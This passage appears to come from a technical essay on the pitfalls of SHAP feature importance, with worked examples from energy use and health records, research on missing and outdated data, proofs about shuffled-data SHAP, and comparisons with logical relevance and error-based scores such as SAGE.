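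*Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables* (Rutter, Millard and colleagues, 2023) estimated ρ for UK Biobank, a large British health study. About 20,000 participants repeated most of their first assessment, typically three to five years later. The next table gives SHAP scores for a linear model, calculated from five of the published figures. The middle column shows the scores if people fluctuate around a stable level and the outcome depends on that level. The last column shows the scores if every difference between visits is a real change and the outcome depends on the current value.

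| Measurement | Agreement between visits (ρ) | Share of score kept, stable level | Share of score kept, current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.93 | 96% | 93% |
| Smoking history | 0.85 | 92% | 85% |
| Vitamin D | 0.55 | 74% | 55% |
| Variation in red blood cell size | 0.52 | 72% | 52% |
| C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation | 0.29 | 54% | 29% |

Two features with equally strong effects can therefore have very different bars because one of them is harder to measure or changes faster. When Rutter and colleagues corrected the associations between the three blood measurements and mortality, all three became stronger. Figures from other populations are similar. *Metabolic Factors Associated with Risk of Renal Cell Carcinoma* estimates regression dilution ratios of 0.90 for body mass index, 0.53 for systolic blood pressure and 0.28 for glucose, based on repeated examinations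 of 133,820 people.

### Training on old records, predicting from current ones

Organisations sometimes train a model on old records and later connect it to a better source. Suppose the electricity supplier trained its model on current electricity use and the old survey, then gets a complete list of heat pumps. The learned effect stays at 9.7, but the recorded prevalence of heat pumps rises from 3% to 6%. The score rises from 0.56 to 1.09 without retraining, almost the correct 1.13. If the analyst updates the rows being explained but not the background data, the score reaches only 0.84.

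For a common feature, the score recovers only partly. If half of homes have a heat pump, it rises from 2.50 to 3.33, well short of 5.00. The model now predicts correctly for homes with a heat pump but overestimates the electricity use of every other home by 3.3 kilowatt-hours a day, because a third of the homes with no listed heat pump in the training data actually had one.

When a quantity drifts, replacing old values with current ones does not raise the score unless the model is retrained. The model still multiplies the values by the shrunken slope *r*β, and the current values are no more spread out than the old ones, so the score stays at *r* times its proper value. If the recorded values instead contain random measurement error, replacing them with exact ones lowers the score, because the exact values vary less. For example, if ρ is 0.5 and βσ is 1, the score drops from 0.56 to 0.40.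 Retraining on the exact values would raise it to 0.80. So a score that falls after a data upgrade can be a sign that the model needs retraining.

A model trained on features and outcomes that are equally old learns the full effect of a heat pump. It predicts correctly from current records, and heat pumps score 1.13. If it is given the old survey instead, it underestimates today's use by 10 kilowatt-hours a day in the 3% of homes with an unlisted heat pump. Testing the model on old outcomes cannot reveal this error, because those homes had no heat pump then.

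### Record age as a feature

An obvious remedy is to add record age as a column, so that the model can treat an old "no heat pump" differently from a new one. Suppose half of the survey records are new and complete, and half date from before anyone had a heat pump. The recording rate is again 50%. Of the homes with old records, 6% now have a heat pump, so homes with old records use an average of 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day more than homes with a new "no heat pump" record.

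| Prevalence today | Heat pump score without record age | Heat pump score with record age | Score of record age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 3.75 | 2.50 |

With record age added as a column, the model learns the full effect of 10 in both cases. This helps a common feature considerably but a rare one only a little, because the rare feature had lost little of its effect. Record age can't show which old records omit a heat pump, so it can't restore the missing prevalence. It also gets a substantial score, although the date of a survey doesn't affect electricity use.

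For a drifting quantity, the model should give older values less weight, which requires an interaction between the value and its age. Suppose the newer half of the recorded values have a correlation of 0.9 with the current values, and the older half have a correlation of 0.3. Using record age raises the explained variance from 36% to 45%. The quantity's own score stays at 0.48 (with βσ = 1), while record age scores 0.12. An analyst who sees that the quantity's bar hasn't changed could wrongly conclude that adding record age didn't improve the model.

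*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) reports that predictions from intensive-care records improved when the models also received the time since the last observation and an indicator for missing values. Doctors test very sick patients more often, so a recent test can itself be a sign of danger. The gain may therefore come from that signal rather than from the models giving less weight to old values.

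### Sparse measurements in health records

In health records, a value is often missing altogether, and researchers have to fill the gap or drop the column. Suppose a share *m* of a feature's values is missing at random and the model is linear. Filling the gaps with the mean leaves the slope at β but gives those rows a SHAP value of zero. Filling them with random draws from the other patients' values keeps the spread but reduces the slope to (1 − *m*)β. Either way, the score falls to 1 − *m* times its full value.

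Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, filled in missing values with random draws in a dementia risk model for UK Biobank. The number of copies of *APOE* ε4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, was missing for 88,961 of 500,410 participants. By the formula, filling these in with random draws would lower the variant's score by about 18% in a linear model. The actual loss may differ because their model used boosted trees and the values weren't missing at random. They acknowledge that random draws may weaken real signals. When they retrained the model with its built-in handling of missing values, the same features ranked at the top and bottom.

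Many studies instead drop variables with missing values, which keeps them out of the SHAP ranking altogether. *Prediction of gastrointestinal hemorrhage in cardiology inpatients using an interpretable XGBoost model* began with 40 variables and removed five that were missing for more than 30% of patients, including HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months (56% missing), and serum albumin (48%). *A SHAP-interpretable machine learning framework for predicting delayed discharge* dropped HbA1c, which was missing for 66 of its 449 knee-replacement patients (15%), and interleukin-6, a marker of inflammation, which was missing for 84 (19%). Both fell below the first study's 30% cutoff.

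For *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, Moshawih, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2026) had national records for about 600,000 people in Jordan. Only 10,130 people qualified for the dataset that required HbA1c and a full set of blood fats, and 517 of them developed cardiovascular disease. Because so many laboratory values were missing, the researchers dropped them from the final model, which let them use 4,672 people, half of whom developed the disease. Use of drugs that lower blood fats had the highest SHAP score in that model. The researchers suggest that these prescriptions partly stand in for the missing cholesterol values.

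A feature's ranking can differ greatly between recording systems. In *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality*, Na Pattalung, Ingviya and Chaichulee (2021) trained the same type of neural network on three intensive-care databases, with seven vital signs and 16 laboratory tests as inputs. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from one Boston hospital, while eICU covers many US hospitals. Staff in Boston recorded vital signs about once an hour, whereas bedside monitors in eICU recorded them up to 20 times an hour. Among the vital signs, respiratory rate ranked first in eICU and second to last in both Boston databases.

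The researchers suggest that combining many noisy readings gives a better picture of the patient. The formula for random error supports this: if a single reading has ρ = 0.5, the mean of five readings with independent errors has ρ = 0.83, and the share of the score kept rises from 71% to 91%. But this increase alone is unlikely to move a feature from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. The databases also differ in their hospitals and patients, and in Boston nurses checked the readings, while the eICU monitors stored them unchecked.

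Laboratory tests, which staff usually repeated once or twice every eight hours, scored lower than vital signs in all three databases. These low scores may be correct, since models trained on laboratory tests alone also predicted deaths less accurately. But that comparison can't show whether this is because the tests are less informative or only because they were done less often.

Even within one hospital, the choice of when to make predictions can change how complete the data are. Lauritsen and colleagues built sepsis models from 19,976 admissions to a Danish hospital. When they sampled patients 12 hours before sepsis began, respiratory rate was missing from 39% of the samples, and its change over time from 81%. When they sampled patients at the moments when staff assessed them, the figures were 0% and 27%. The second model learned more from changes over time. Its samples also contained far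 fewer sepsis cases, so more complete data may not be the only reason.

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, separated the age of measurements from their number. The models used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict deaths in hospital. On test data from 43,878 eICU patients, Pike deleted either the last 12 hours of measurements or the same number at random. Deleting the latest measurements worsened every model's predictions more. For a model that used values and their trends, it raised log loss, a measure of error that penalizes confident mistakes, by 0.007 more than random deletion did. For comparison, adding trends to the latest values had lowered log loss by 0.014. Pike did not retrain the models after the deletions or calculate SHAP values, so the experiment shows that old measurements predict less well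 but doesn't measure how much their SHAP importance would fall.

### When the act of recording predicts the outcome

A badly kept column can also score too high. Suppose doctors order a blood test for 30% of patients, who are on average 10 percentage points more likely to die than the others. Among the tested patients, the result is unrelated to the outcome. If the software fills the gaps with −1 and every real result is positive, a decision tree can separate tested from untested patients with one split. The column then scores 2 × 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 4.2 percentage points, which the chart shows as the importance of the blood test, although its results don't help predict the outcome.

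Na Pattalung and colleagues coded unmeasured variables as −1, so their scores may include some credit for whether a variable was measured. In an additive model, adding a separate yes/no column for "tested" would shift the 4.2 points to that column and reduce the test result's score to zero.

*Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which such patterns arise. The first is informative presence, where sicker people visit the doctor more often. The second is informative observation, where the decision to measure something during a visit may also depend on aspects of the patient's health that the other columns don't capture. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined records from 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients with life-threatening disease, class 4 on a standard health scale, had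 laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest patients.

Agniel and colleagues used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to study how well orders for laboratory tests predict survival three years later. For 233 of 272 tests, simply having the test ordered was associated with survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. The association was usually with worse survival, but for 22 tests, such as those common in routine check-ups, it was with better survival.

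They then compared the results of each test with the timing of its orders: the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same type. For 174 tests, the results, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68%). Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. Doctors rarely test a patient in the middle of the night without a reason. Night-time tests also mostly involve people already in hospital, which explained part of the difference but not all of it.

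The models used one type of test at a time, so timing may not predict better than results in a model with hundreds of columns. But the 68% does show that a SHAP score for a column with gaps may reflect a doctor's suspicion as well as what the test measured. Deleting the columns for test orders isn't enough to prevent this, according to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, because the same suspicion may prompt staff to take other measurements.

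Missing values can also be a sign of illness. In the dementia study, Kavaklı and Tek found that 37 of their 38 predictors had gaps, and all 37 were missing more often among people who later developed dementia. For 33 of them, the association remained after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. The researchers had filled the gaps with random draws to keep this information from the model. An older dementia model did better when it could use the gaps, with an average precision (a summary of how well the highest-risk people are identified) of 0.127 instead of 0.118. Some of that difference may come from the noise that random draws add, rather than from information in the gaps.

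Recording habits can change without any change in patients' health. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the example of nurses who write a note only when they find a problem, so a missing note suggests that they found none. If the hospital starts to require a tick for every routine check, every check leaves a record, and the presence or absence of a record no longer shows whether the nurse found a problem.

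Pike tested whether such patterns carry over from one hospital to another. Adding the timing and frequency of measurements to a model trained on 7,762 Boston patients improved its predictions for later patients at the same hospital, but did not clearly improve them in the eICU hospitals. When Pike trained the models on eICU data instead, the same information helped in eICU hospitals left out of training and in Boston, even with only 7,762 training patients. Pike suggests that recording patterns may transfer better if the training data cover enough different ways of working.

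## Whether a model can depend on a feature that scores zero

Solar panels scored only 0.30 in the rating model, but the score was above zero because the model depends on them. A score of exactly zero seems to show that a model doesn't depend on a feature at all. A model depends on a feature if its output changes when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. If it doesn't, an analyst can delete the column without changing any prediction.

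The inference from a zero score to no dependence has two steps:

1. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is zero, its SHAP value is zero in every row.
2. If its SHAP value is zero in every row, the model's output doesn't change with the feature.

Step 1 always holds, because absolute values can't cancel. Step 2 holds for additive models over the values in the data. In these models, a feature's SHAP value is its contribution minus its average contribution, so if the SHAP value is zero in every row, the contribution never varies. In a model with interactions, however, a SHAP value is an average of changes in the prediction, which may be positive or negative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that these changes can cancel in every row at once.

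### Data on a ring

Their example has two features, and all the data points lie on a ring in the plane. The model depends on feature 1 even on the ring, where two points with the same value of feature 2 can have different outputs. Yet the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point on the ring.

This is possible because interventional SHAP replaces some of a row's values with values from other rows, which can create combinations that never occur. These combinations lie in the hole of the ring or in the corners outside it, where the data don't constrain the model's outputs. The outputs there can therefore take whatever values make the SHAP values on the ring zero.

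Bhattacharjee and colleagues found suitable outputs by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. They divided the plane into a grid with one output per cell. Every SHAP value is then a weighted sum of the outputs, so they could set all the SHAP values on the ring to zero and find the largest possible difference in output between two cells that differ only in feature 1.

A nine-cell table of the model's outputs is enough to check the effect by hand. The data consist of four equally common rows, whose outputs are in bold. The other five combinations never occur.

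| | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 | Feature 2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature 1 = 0** | −3 | **1** | −3 |
| **Feature 1 = 1** | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| **Feature 1 = 2** | 3 | **−1** | 3 |

In the two real rows where feature 2 is 1, changing feature 1 from 0 to 2 moves the output from 1 to −1, so the model depends on feature 1.

In the row where feature 1 is 0 and feature 2 is 1, the model outputs 1. The average output over the four rows is 0. If only feature 1 is known, SHAP fills in feature 2 from the data, where it is 1 half of the time, 0 a quarter of the time and 2 a quarter of the time. The average output is then ½ × 1 + ¼ × (−3) + ¼ × (−3) = −1. If only feature 2 is known, the average output is ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0. Adding feature 1 first therefore lowers the prediction by 1, and adding it second raises the prediction by 1. The SHAP value of feature 1 is the mean of these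 two changes, which is zero.

In the row with an output of −1, the changes have the opposite signs, and in the remaining two rows both changes are zero. Feature 1 therefore scores zero. Feature 2 scores 0.5, and its SHAP values are +1 and −1 in two rows where it has the same value. Observational SHAP never uses the impossible combinations, and in this table it gives all the credit to feature 1.

### Whether trained models do this

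Feature 1 scores exactly zero only if the model returns specific values for the impossible combinations. If the corner cells contained −2 and 2 instead of −3 and 3, feature 1 would score 0.125. In a linear model that returns 1 minus feature 1, it scores 0.5, even though that model makes the same predictions in all four real rows.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a perfect cancellation by chance, but it doesn't prevent a partial one, because combinations of feature values that never occur in the training data don't affect the training error. A model's outputs for those combinations depend on how that type of model extrapolates. Two models can therefore give the same outputs on every real row but very different scores to the same feature, and comparing their accuracy on real data can't show which score to believe.

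An optimiser designed the paper's examples, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. Someone could also design such a model to mislead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Slack and others used SHAP's reliance on unrealistic combinations to make an unfair algorithm look fair. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also list ten recent scientific papers that use mean absolute SHAP. Most of these researchers concentrate on the top features and are cautious about using the score to discard the rest.

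An analyst can also test for dependence directly by changing only one column's value in some rows and comparing the predictions. In the nine-cell table, one such change is enough to show that the model uses feature 1. A few unchanged predictions wouldn't prove that a model doesn't use a feature, because the feature might affect predictions only in other rows.

### Shuffling the columns first

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a simple fix, which is to shuffle each column of the data separately before running SHAP. Every column keeps its values but loses its connection to the others. The analyst then uses the shuffled rows both as the background data and as the rows to explain, and averages the absolute SHAP values as usual. This requires no changes to the SHAP software.

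In the nine-cell example, shuffling produces all nine combinations. Feature 1 has a SHAP value of −2 or +2 in the four corner cells, which together make up a quarter of the shuffled rows, and zero elsewhere, so its score rises from 0 to 0.5.

Write μ for the distribution of the original data and μ\* for the shuffled one, in which each feature has the same distribution as before but is independent of the others. The *extended support*, supp(μ\*), is the set of combinations that can occur after shuffling. The paper's Theorem 6 shows that step 2 of the inference is valid there:

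$$\phi_i(\mu,f,x)=0\ \text{ for all }x\in\operatorname{supp}(\mu^*)\iff f\text{ does not depend on feature }i\text{ on }\operatorname{supp}(\mu^*).$$

The proof splits the SHAP value into two parts, $\phi_i=A_if-B_if$. $A_if$ is a weighted average of *v(S)* over the feature sets that include feature *i*, and $B_if$ is the same average over the sets that leave it out. $B_if$ can't depend on feature *i*, because SHAP always fills that feature in from the background. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, the two parts are equal, so $A_if$ can't depend on feature *i* either.

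The last step is to show that the model *f* ignores feature *i* if $A_if$ does. The operation $A_i$ turns functions that ignore feature *i* into functions that also ignore it, so this follows if $A_i$ is reversible. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that it is. One of the sets in $A_if$ contains every feature, and for that set *v(S)* is the model's own prediction, with a weight of 1/*d* for *d* features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the theory of Lie algebras, which handles operations whose order matters, to prove that the other terms can't cancel this one. The argument fails on the ring alone, because $A_if$ at a point on the ring also depends on the model's outputs off the ring.

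Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so Theorem 11 covers small ones. It assumes that the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP on the shuffled data is at most ε, there is a function *g* that ignores the feature and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu^*}\bigl[(f(x)-g(x))^2\bigr]\le d^2\varepsilon.$$

Shuffling makes the features independent, so reversing $A_i$ can magnify a function's root mean square by at most a factor of *d*. The mean squared error of *g* is therefore at most *d*² times the mean squared SHAP value. No SHAP value here exceeds 1 in absolute value, so its square is at most its absolute value, which gives the bound.

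The factor *d*² in the step from squared SHAP values to squared error can be necessary when features interact strongly. Suppose a model has ten independent yes/no features, each present in half of the rows, and returns 1 if an even number of them are present and 0 otherwise. Changing any one feature flips the output. But the expected output stays at ½ until all ten features are known, then moves by ½ to either 0 or 1. SHAP divides that change equally among the ten, so each has a value of only ±0.05. The best function that ignores one of the features is a constant ½, with a squared error of 0.25, which is 10² times the mean squared SHAP value of 0.0025.

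Covering such models makes Theorem 11's guarantee weak for tables with many features. A constant prediction of ½ ignores every feature, and its squared error never exceeds 0.25, so the theorem adds information only when ε is below 1/(4*d*²). This threshold is 0.0025 for ten features and about 0.00004 for the 79 features in the mortality data that Lundberg and colleagues used.

Theorem 12 extends the result to KernelSHAP. The bound becomes *d*²(ε + η), where η is the gap between the score on a finite sample and its limit as the sample grows. The theorem holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values poorly, because KernelSHAP's own limit has the properties required for the proof. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted to make a common practice safer, but they don't recommend either method as a first choice for removing features, since better ones exist.

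### What the average error leaves out

Theorem 11 limits the average error over shuffled rows. For a rare feature, that average can be small even if a few rows lose the feature's whole effect.

In the additive rating model, the SHAP value of solar panels depends only on the panel column. Shuffling only rearranges that column's values, so the score stays at 0.30. Removing the column and giving every home the average panel contribution changes the predictions by a root mean square of only 1.5 points, but it lowers the predicted rating of each home with panels by 14.85 points. If 0.1% of homes have panels, the two figures are 0.47 and 14.99.

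A developer who accepts a root mean square change of half a point would remove the rarer feature. That decision is consistent with the theorem, which limits how many shuffled rows can have large errors but not how large any one error can be. Someone who needs protection for every home should look at the largest change in the rows that have the feature.

Shuffled rows can also differ greatly from real ones. Suppose ten yes/no columns are all "yes" in half of the rows and all "no" in the rest. Only two of the 1,024 possible combinations are real, and they make up about 0.2% of the shuffled data. A function that ignores one feature could be badly wrong for both real combinations and still have a small average error over the shuffled data. A feature can also get a high score because the model responds to it only in combinations that never occur in the real data.

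Shuffling also can't add panels if no home in the sample has them. Theorem 6 then covers only homes without panels, so a score of zero can't show how the model would treat a home with panels.

### A logical definition of relevance

The computer scientists Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva criticise SHAP for its explanations of single predictions. In place of average changes, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a logical standard. A set of features *S* is sufficient for the prediction in row *v* if fixing those features guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the others take:

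$$\text{for every }x,\quad x_S=v_S\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=f(v).$$

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature would leave a set that no longer guarantees the prediction. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values one could change to alter the prediction.

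The two researchers apply this definition to a hypothetical college in *Explainability is Not a Game*. A decision tree predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will join:

| Student | Humanities | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours student, any household | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other student, non-urban household | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Other student, urban household | 0 | 7 | 0 |

For an honours student from an urban household who studies science, the model predicts one activity. Honours status alone guarantees that prediction, so it is relevant. Household and field of study are irrelevant, because changing either or both does not change the prediction for an honours student.

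The SHAP values give a different picture. If all 12 combinations are equally likely, honours status has a SHAP value of exactly 0, the urban household has 1/12 and the field of study has −½. The zero comes from four changes that cancel:

| Already known | Average prediction before | After adding honours status | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.42 | 1 | −0.42 | 1/3 |
| Urban household | 1.67 | 1 | −0.67 | 1/6 |
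| Science | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 1/6 |
| Household and science | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 1/3 |

The result also depends on predictions for students who are nothing like the one in question. If the predictions for arts students outside the honours programme were 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 7, honours status would have a SHAP value of 0.28, the largest of the three, even though the predictions for honours students would be unchanged.

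This cancellation affects only some students. Honours status has a SHAP value of zero for four of the 12 combinations, but its mean absolute SHAP value over all 12 is 0.47. Theorem 6 guarantees that this mean is above zero, because every combination occurs and the model depends on honours status. The example is therefore a serious warning about reading one student's explanation, but unlike the ring, it doesn't show that the averaged score can be zero for a feature the model depends on.

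The article checks how common such conflicts are by examining every non-constant function of four yes/no features that returns 0 or 1. One kind of mismatch between SHAP and logical relevance appears in more than 99% of these functions, and another in only 1.9%. None of the functions shows the complete reversal found in the college example, where every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant one gets a non-zero value. The percentages aren't estimates for models in use, because they cover all possible functions of this kind, most of which no one would ever train.

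The problem also affects regression models. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, describe a regression tree with two yes/no features. When feature 1 is present, the output is always 1. When it is absent, the output is 1.5 with feature 2 and −0.5 without it. For a row with both features, only a change in feature 1 can alter the output, but feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0 and feature 2 has 0.25. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, and to arbitrarily smooth models, so the sudden jumps in decision trees aren't the cause.

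### Corrected scores

*The Explanation Game* (2025) points out that Shapley's rule gives different values for each choice of *v(S)*. Létoffé and colleagues (AAAI 2025) keep the rule and replace *v(S)*. In their main correction, *v(S)* is 1 if the set *S* is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. They prove that a feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the college example, honours status scores 1 and the other two features score 0. For numerical outputs, they treat two predictions as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

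This correction would treat a rare feature very differently. Suppose the rating model has only two features, panels worth 15 points and loft insulation worth 2, and the tolerance is 5 points. Fixing the panels keeps any home's rating within 5 points, but fixing the insulation doesn't. Panels therefore score 1 in every home and insulation scores 0, regardless of how many homes have either. With a tolerance of 1 point, both features would have to stay fixed, and each would score ½.

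This score doesn't depend on how common a feature is, so rarity alone can't reduce a feature's score to zero. But for the same reason, it doesn't measure which feature accounts for more of the variation across the housing stock, and the choice of tolerance can determine the ranking.

Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist, even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores are quick to compute. They therefore offer sSHAP, a version that is faster to compute because it runs the existing software on the simpler yes-or-no question of whether the prediction stays the same. In the college example, sSHAP gives honours status a score of ½ and the other features 0.

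They compared the two tools on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and sSHAP did so for none. The trees came from an earlier paper that set out to demonstrate SHAP's failures, so this result is weak evidence of how often SHAP fails on ordinary models. sSHAP is not guaranteed to be reliable, because SHAP can also mislead for models with yes/no outputs. Marques-Silva (2026), in the July talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, moves from SHAP to an alternative called nuSHAP.

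### Whether SHAP and logic answer the same question

A defender of SHAP can reply that it measures how the average prediction changes as feature values become known. Logical relevance instead concerns sufficiency, meaning which feature values guarantee one prediction. If nothing else is known about a student, learning that she studies science lowers the average prediction from 1.42 activities to 0.50. A negative SHAP value for science correctly reflects that change, even though her field of study no longer affects the prediction once her honours status is known.

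Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated a version of this reply. They acknowledge that some explanation methods aim to rank features by importance rather than select a sufficient set, but note that other researchers have found faults with SHAP as a ranking too. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds that SHAP values fail to match adversarial examples, which are inputs changed in a way that alters the prediction. This is weaker support than it seems, because *Explainability is Not a Game* shows that the smallest such changes never include a logically irrelevant feature, so the comparison largely repeats the first test.

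The reply justifies the non-zero values for household and field of study, because a measure of average change need not agree with logical relevance. Létoffé and colleagues assume that it should when they object that SHAP "misleads" whenever the two differ. But the reply doesn't justify the usual reading of a zero. Earlier work on Shapley explanations, which Huang and Marques-Silva cite, took a zero to mean that a feature makes no contribution. Honours status changed the average prediction in all four cases in the table, by between 0.42 and 0.67 activities, and still received a zero.

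## Unused by the model, useless for prediction, or without effect in the world

Readers draw three conclusions from a SHAP score near zero: that this model makes little use of the feature, that no model would predict better with it, and that the real quantity it records has no effect on the outcome. These are ordered from weakest to strongest, and none implies the next.

A minimum leaf size can keep a tree model from using the solar panel column, even though the column would help a model with smaller leaves predict better.

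Suppose a table of homes contains both the thickness of the wall insulation and the measured heat loss, and insulation affects gas use only by reducing heat loss. If a model has an accurate figure for heat loss, adding the thickness won't improve its prediction of gas use, but insulating a house would still cut its gas use.

### Strong and weak relevance

Write $X_i$ for a feature, $X_{-i}$ for all the other features and $Y$ for the outcome. The feature adds nothing to what the others already give if $Y$ and $X_i$ are conditionally independent:

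$$P(Y\mid X_i,X_{-i})=P(Y\mid X_{-i}).$$

In the 1990s, Ron Kohavi and George John used this idea to define two degrees of relevance, which *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) restates. A feature is strongly relevant if the equation fails for some combination of values that can occur, which means the feature has information that no other column can replace. A feature is weakly relevant, meaning informative but replaceable, if the equation holds but would fail with some smaller set of features in place of $X_{-i}$.

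Whether a feature counts as strongly or weakly relevant depends on the other columns in the table as well as on the feature. *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* points out that if someone adds an exact copy of a strongly relevant column, both copies become only weakly relevant. *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (2011) describes a contest dataset with 20 relevant features, none of them strongly relevant. Five were the coordinates of a point, and the other 15 were combinations of those five.

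A strongly relevant feature can also be useless for prediction on its own. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example equivalent to flipping two fair coins, where the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one coin doesn't help predict the outcome, which is certain once both are known.

*The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* defines strong relevance slightly differently, as a loss of accuracy in an ideal classifier when the feature is removed. By this definition, a feature can greatly change the risk of a rare outcome without being strongly relevant. For example, if a condition raises a patient's risk of death from 2% to 20%, a classifier that picks the more likely outcome predicts survival with or without the condition, so removing the feature doesn't reduce its accuracy.

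Neither definition measures how much a feature matters, so one that matters in only one home in a million still counts as strongly relevant. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) measures the degree of relevance with conditional mutual information, which is the amount of information a feature adds about the outcome once the other features are known. It is positive exactly when the feature is strongly relevant.

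### Two proxies for one cause

Suppose an electricity supplier wants to predict a home's daily use, which depends on how cold it is outside. Each standard deviation of cold adds 10 kilowatt-hours, and other influences add variation with a standard deviation of 5 kilowatt-hours. The supplier has readings from two nearby weather stations, A and B, each equal to the true cold plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

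| Best linear model with | SHAP score of A | SHAP score of B | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stations | 3.99 | 3.99 | 25.5 |
| Station A only | 7.94 | – | 26.0 |
| Neither station | – | – | 125.0 |

With both stations in the model, each gets half the credit. Dropping either one raises the error by only 0.5, but dropping both raises it by 99.5. An analyst who discards every feature with a score below 5 would remove both stations and lose nearly all of the model's predictive power.

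A current proxy can lower the importance of an old record in the same way. In the earlier heat pump example, 6% of homes had a heat pump, the old survey listed half of them, and the survey column scored 0.56. Suppose we add a column for a special tariff used by 90% of homes with heat pumps and no others, and that among homes with heat pumps, being on the tariff is unrelated to being in the survey. In a retrained linear model, the tariff scores 0.92 and the survey column drops to 0.11. A tree model can learn that either column is enough to identify a heat pump, in which case the tariff scores 0.76 and the survey 0.31. If every home with a heat pump used the tariff, the best model would not need the survey.

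The heat pumps themselves still add 10 kilowatt-hours a day in each of these cases, but the chart attributes most of their effect to a tariff.

### Scores that use the outcomes

Mean absolute SHAP doesn't use the actual outcomes. Three common alternatives do, by measuring how much worse the predictions become without a feature:

- **Permutation importance** shuffles one column, keeps the model and records the rise in error.
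- **Leave-one-feature-out refitting** deletes the column, trains a new model and records the rise in error.
- **SAGE** (Shapley additive global importance) keeps the model and applies Shapley's rule to the reduction in error that each set of features brings.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE. For a model *f* with loss ℓ, they define the value of a set *S* as

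$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr],$$

where $f_S$ is the average prediction when only the features in *S* are known. Their definition fills in the other features observationally, but their algorithm uses the interventional version as an approximation.

A rare feature does better on these scores. Suppose a yes/no feature is independent of the others, and the model has learned its true effect β. Without the feature, the best prediction uses its average contribution, β*p*. The prediction is then off by β(1 − *p*) in a share *p* of rows and by β*p* in the rest, so the mean squared error rises by

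$$p\,\beta^2(1-p)^2+(1-p)\,\beta^2p^2=\beta^2p(1-p).$$

In an additive model, refitting and SAGE both give this number. Permutation importance is twice as large, because replacing a feature's value with a shuffled one causes more error than replacing it with the average.

| Score | Solar panels (15 points, 1% of homes) | Loft insulation (2 points, 50% of homes) | One of the two weather stations |
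|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.30 | 1.00 | 3.99 |
| Permutation importance | 4.46 | 2.00 | 50.0 |
| Leave-one-feature-out | 2.23 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| SAGE | 2.23 | 1.00 | 49.8 |

(The first row is in the units of the outcome and the others are in squared units, so only comparisons within a row make sense.)

All three error-based scores rank solar panels above loft insulation, the reverse of the SHAP ranking. The squared-error loss β²*p*(1 − *p*) equals the SHAP score 2β*p*(1 − *p*) multiplied by β/2, so when two features have the same SHAP score, removing the one with the larger effect increases the squared error more. Panels have the same SHAP score, 0.30, as a 0.6-point feature found in half of homes, but removing panels increases the squared error about 25 times as much. The root mean square of the SHAP values gives the same ranking, so the squared-error loss has the same limitation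 when panels are very rare.

An error-based score can still make panels look dispensable. If ratings scatter around their expected values with a standard deviation of 10 points, dropping the panel column raises the root mean square error only from 10 to 10.11. A developer who watches overall accuracy might not notice the large errors for homes with panels.

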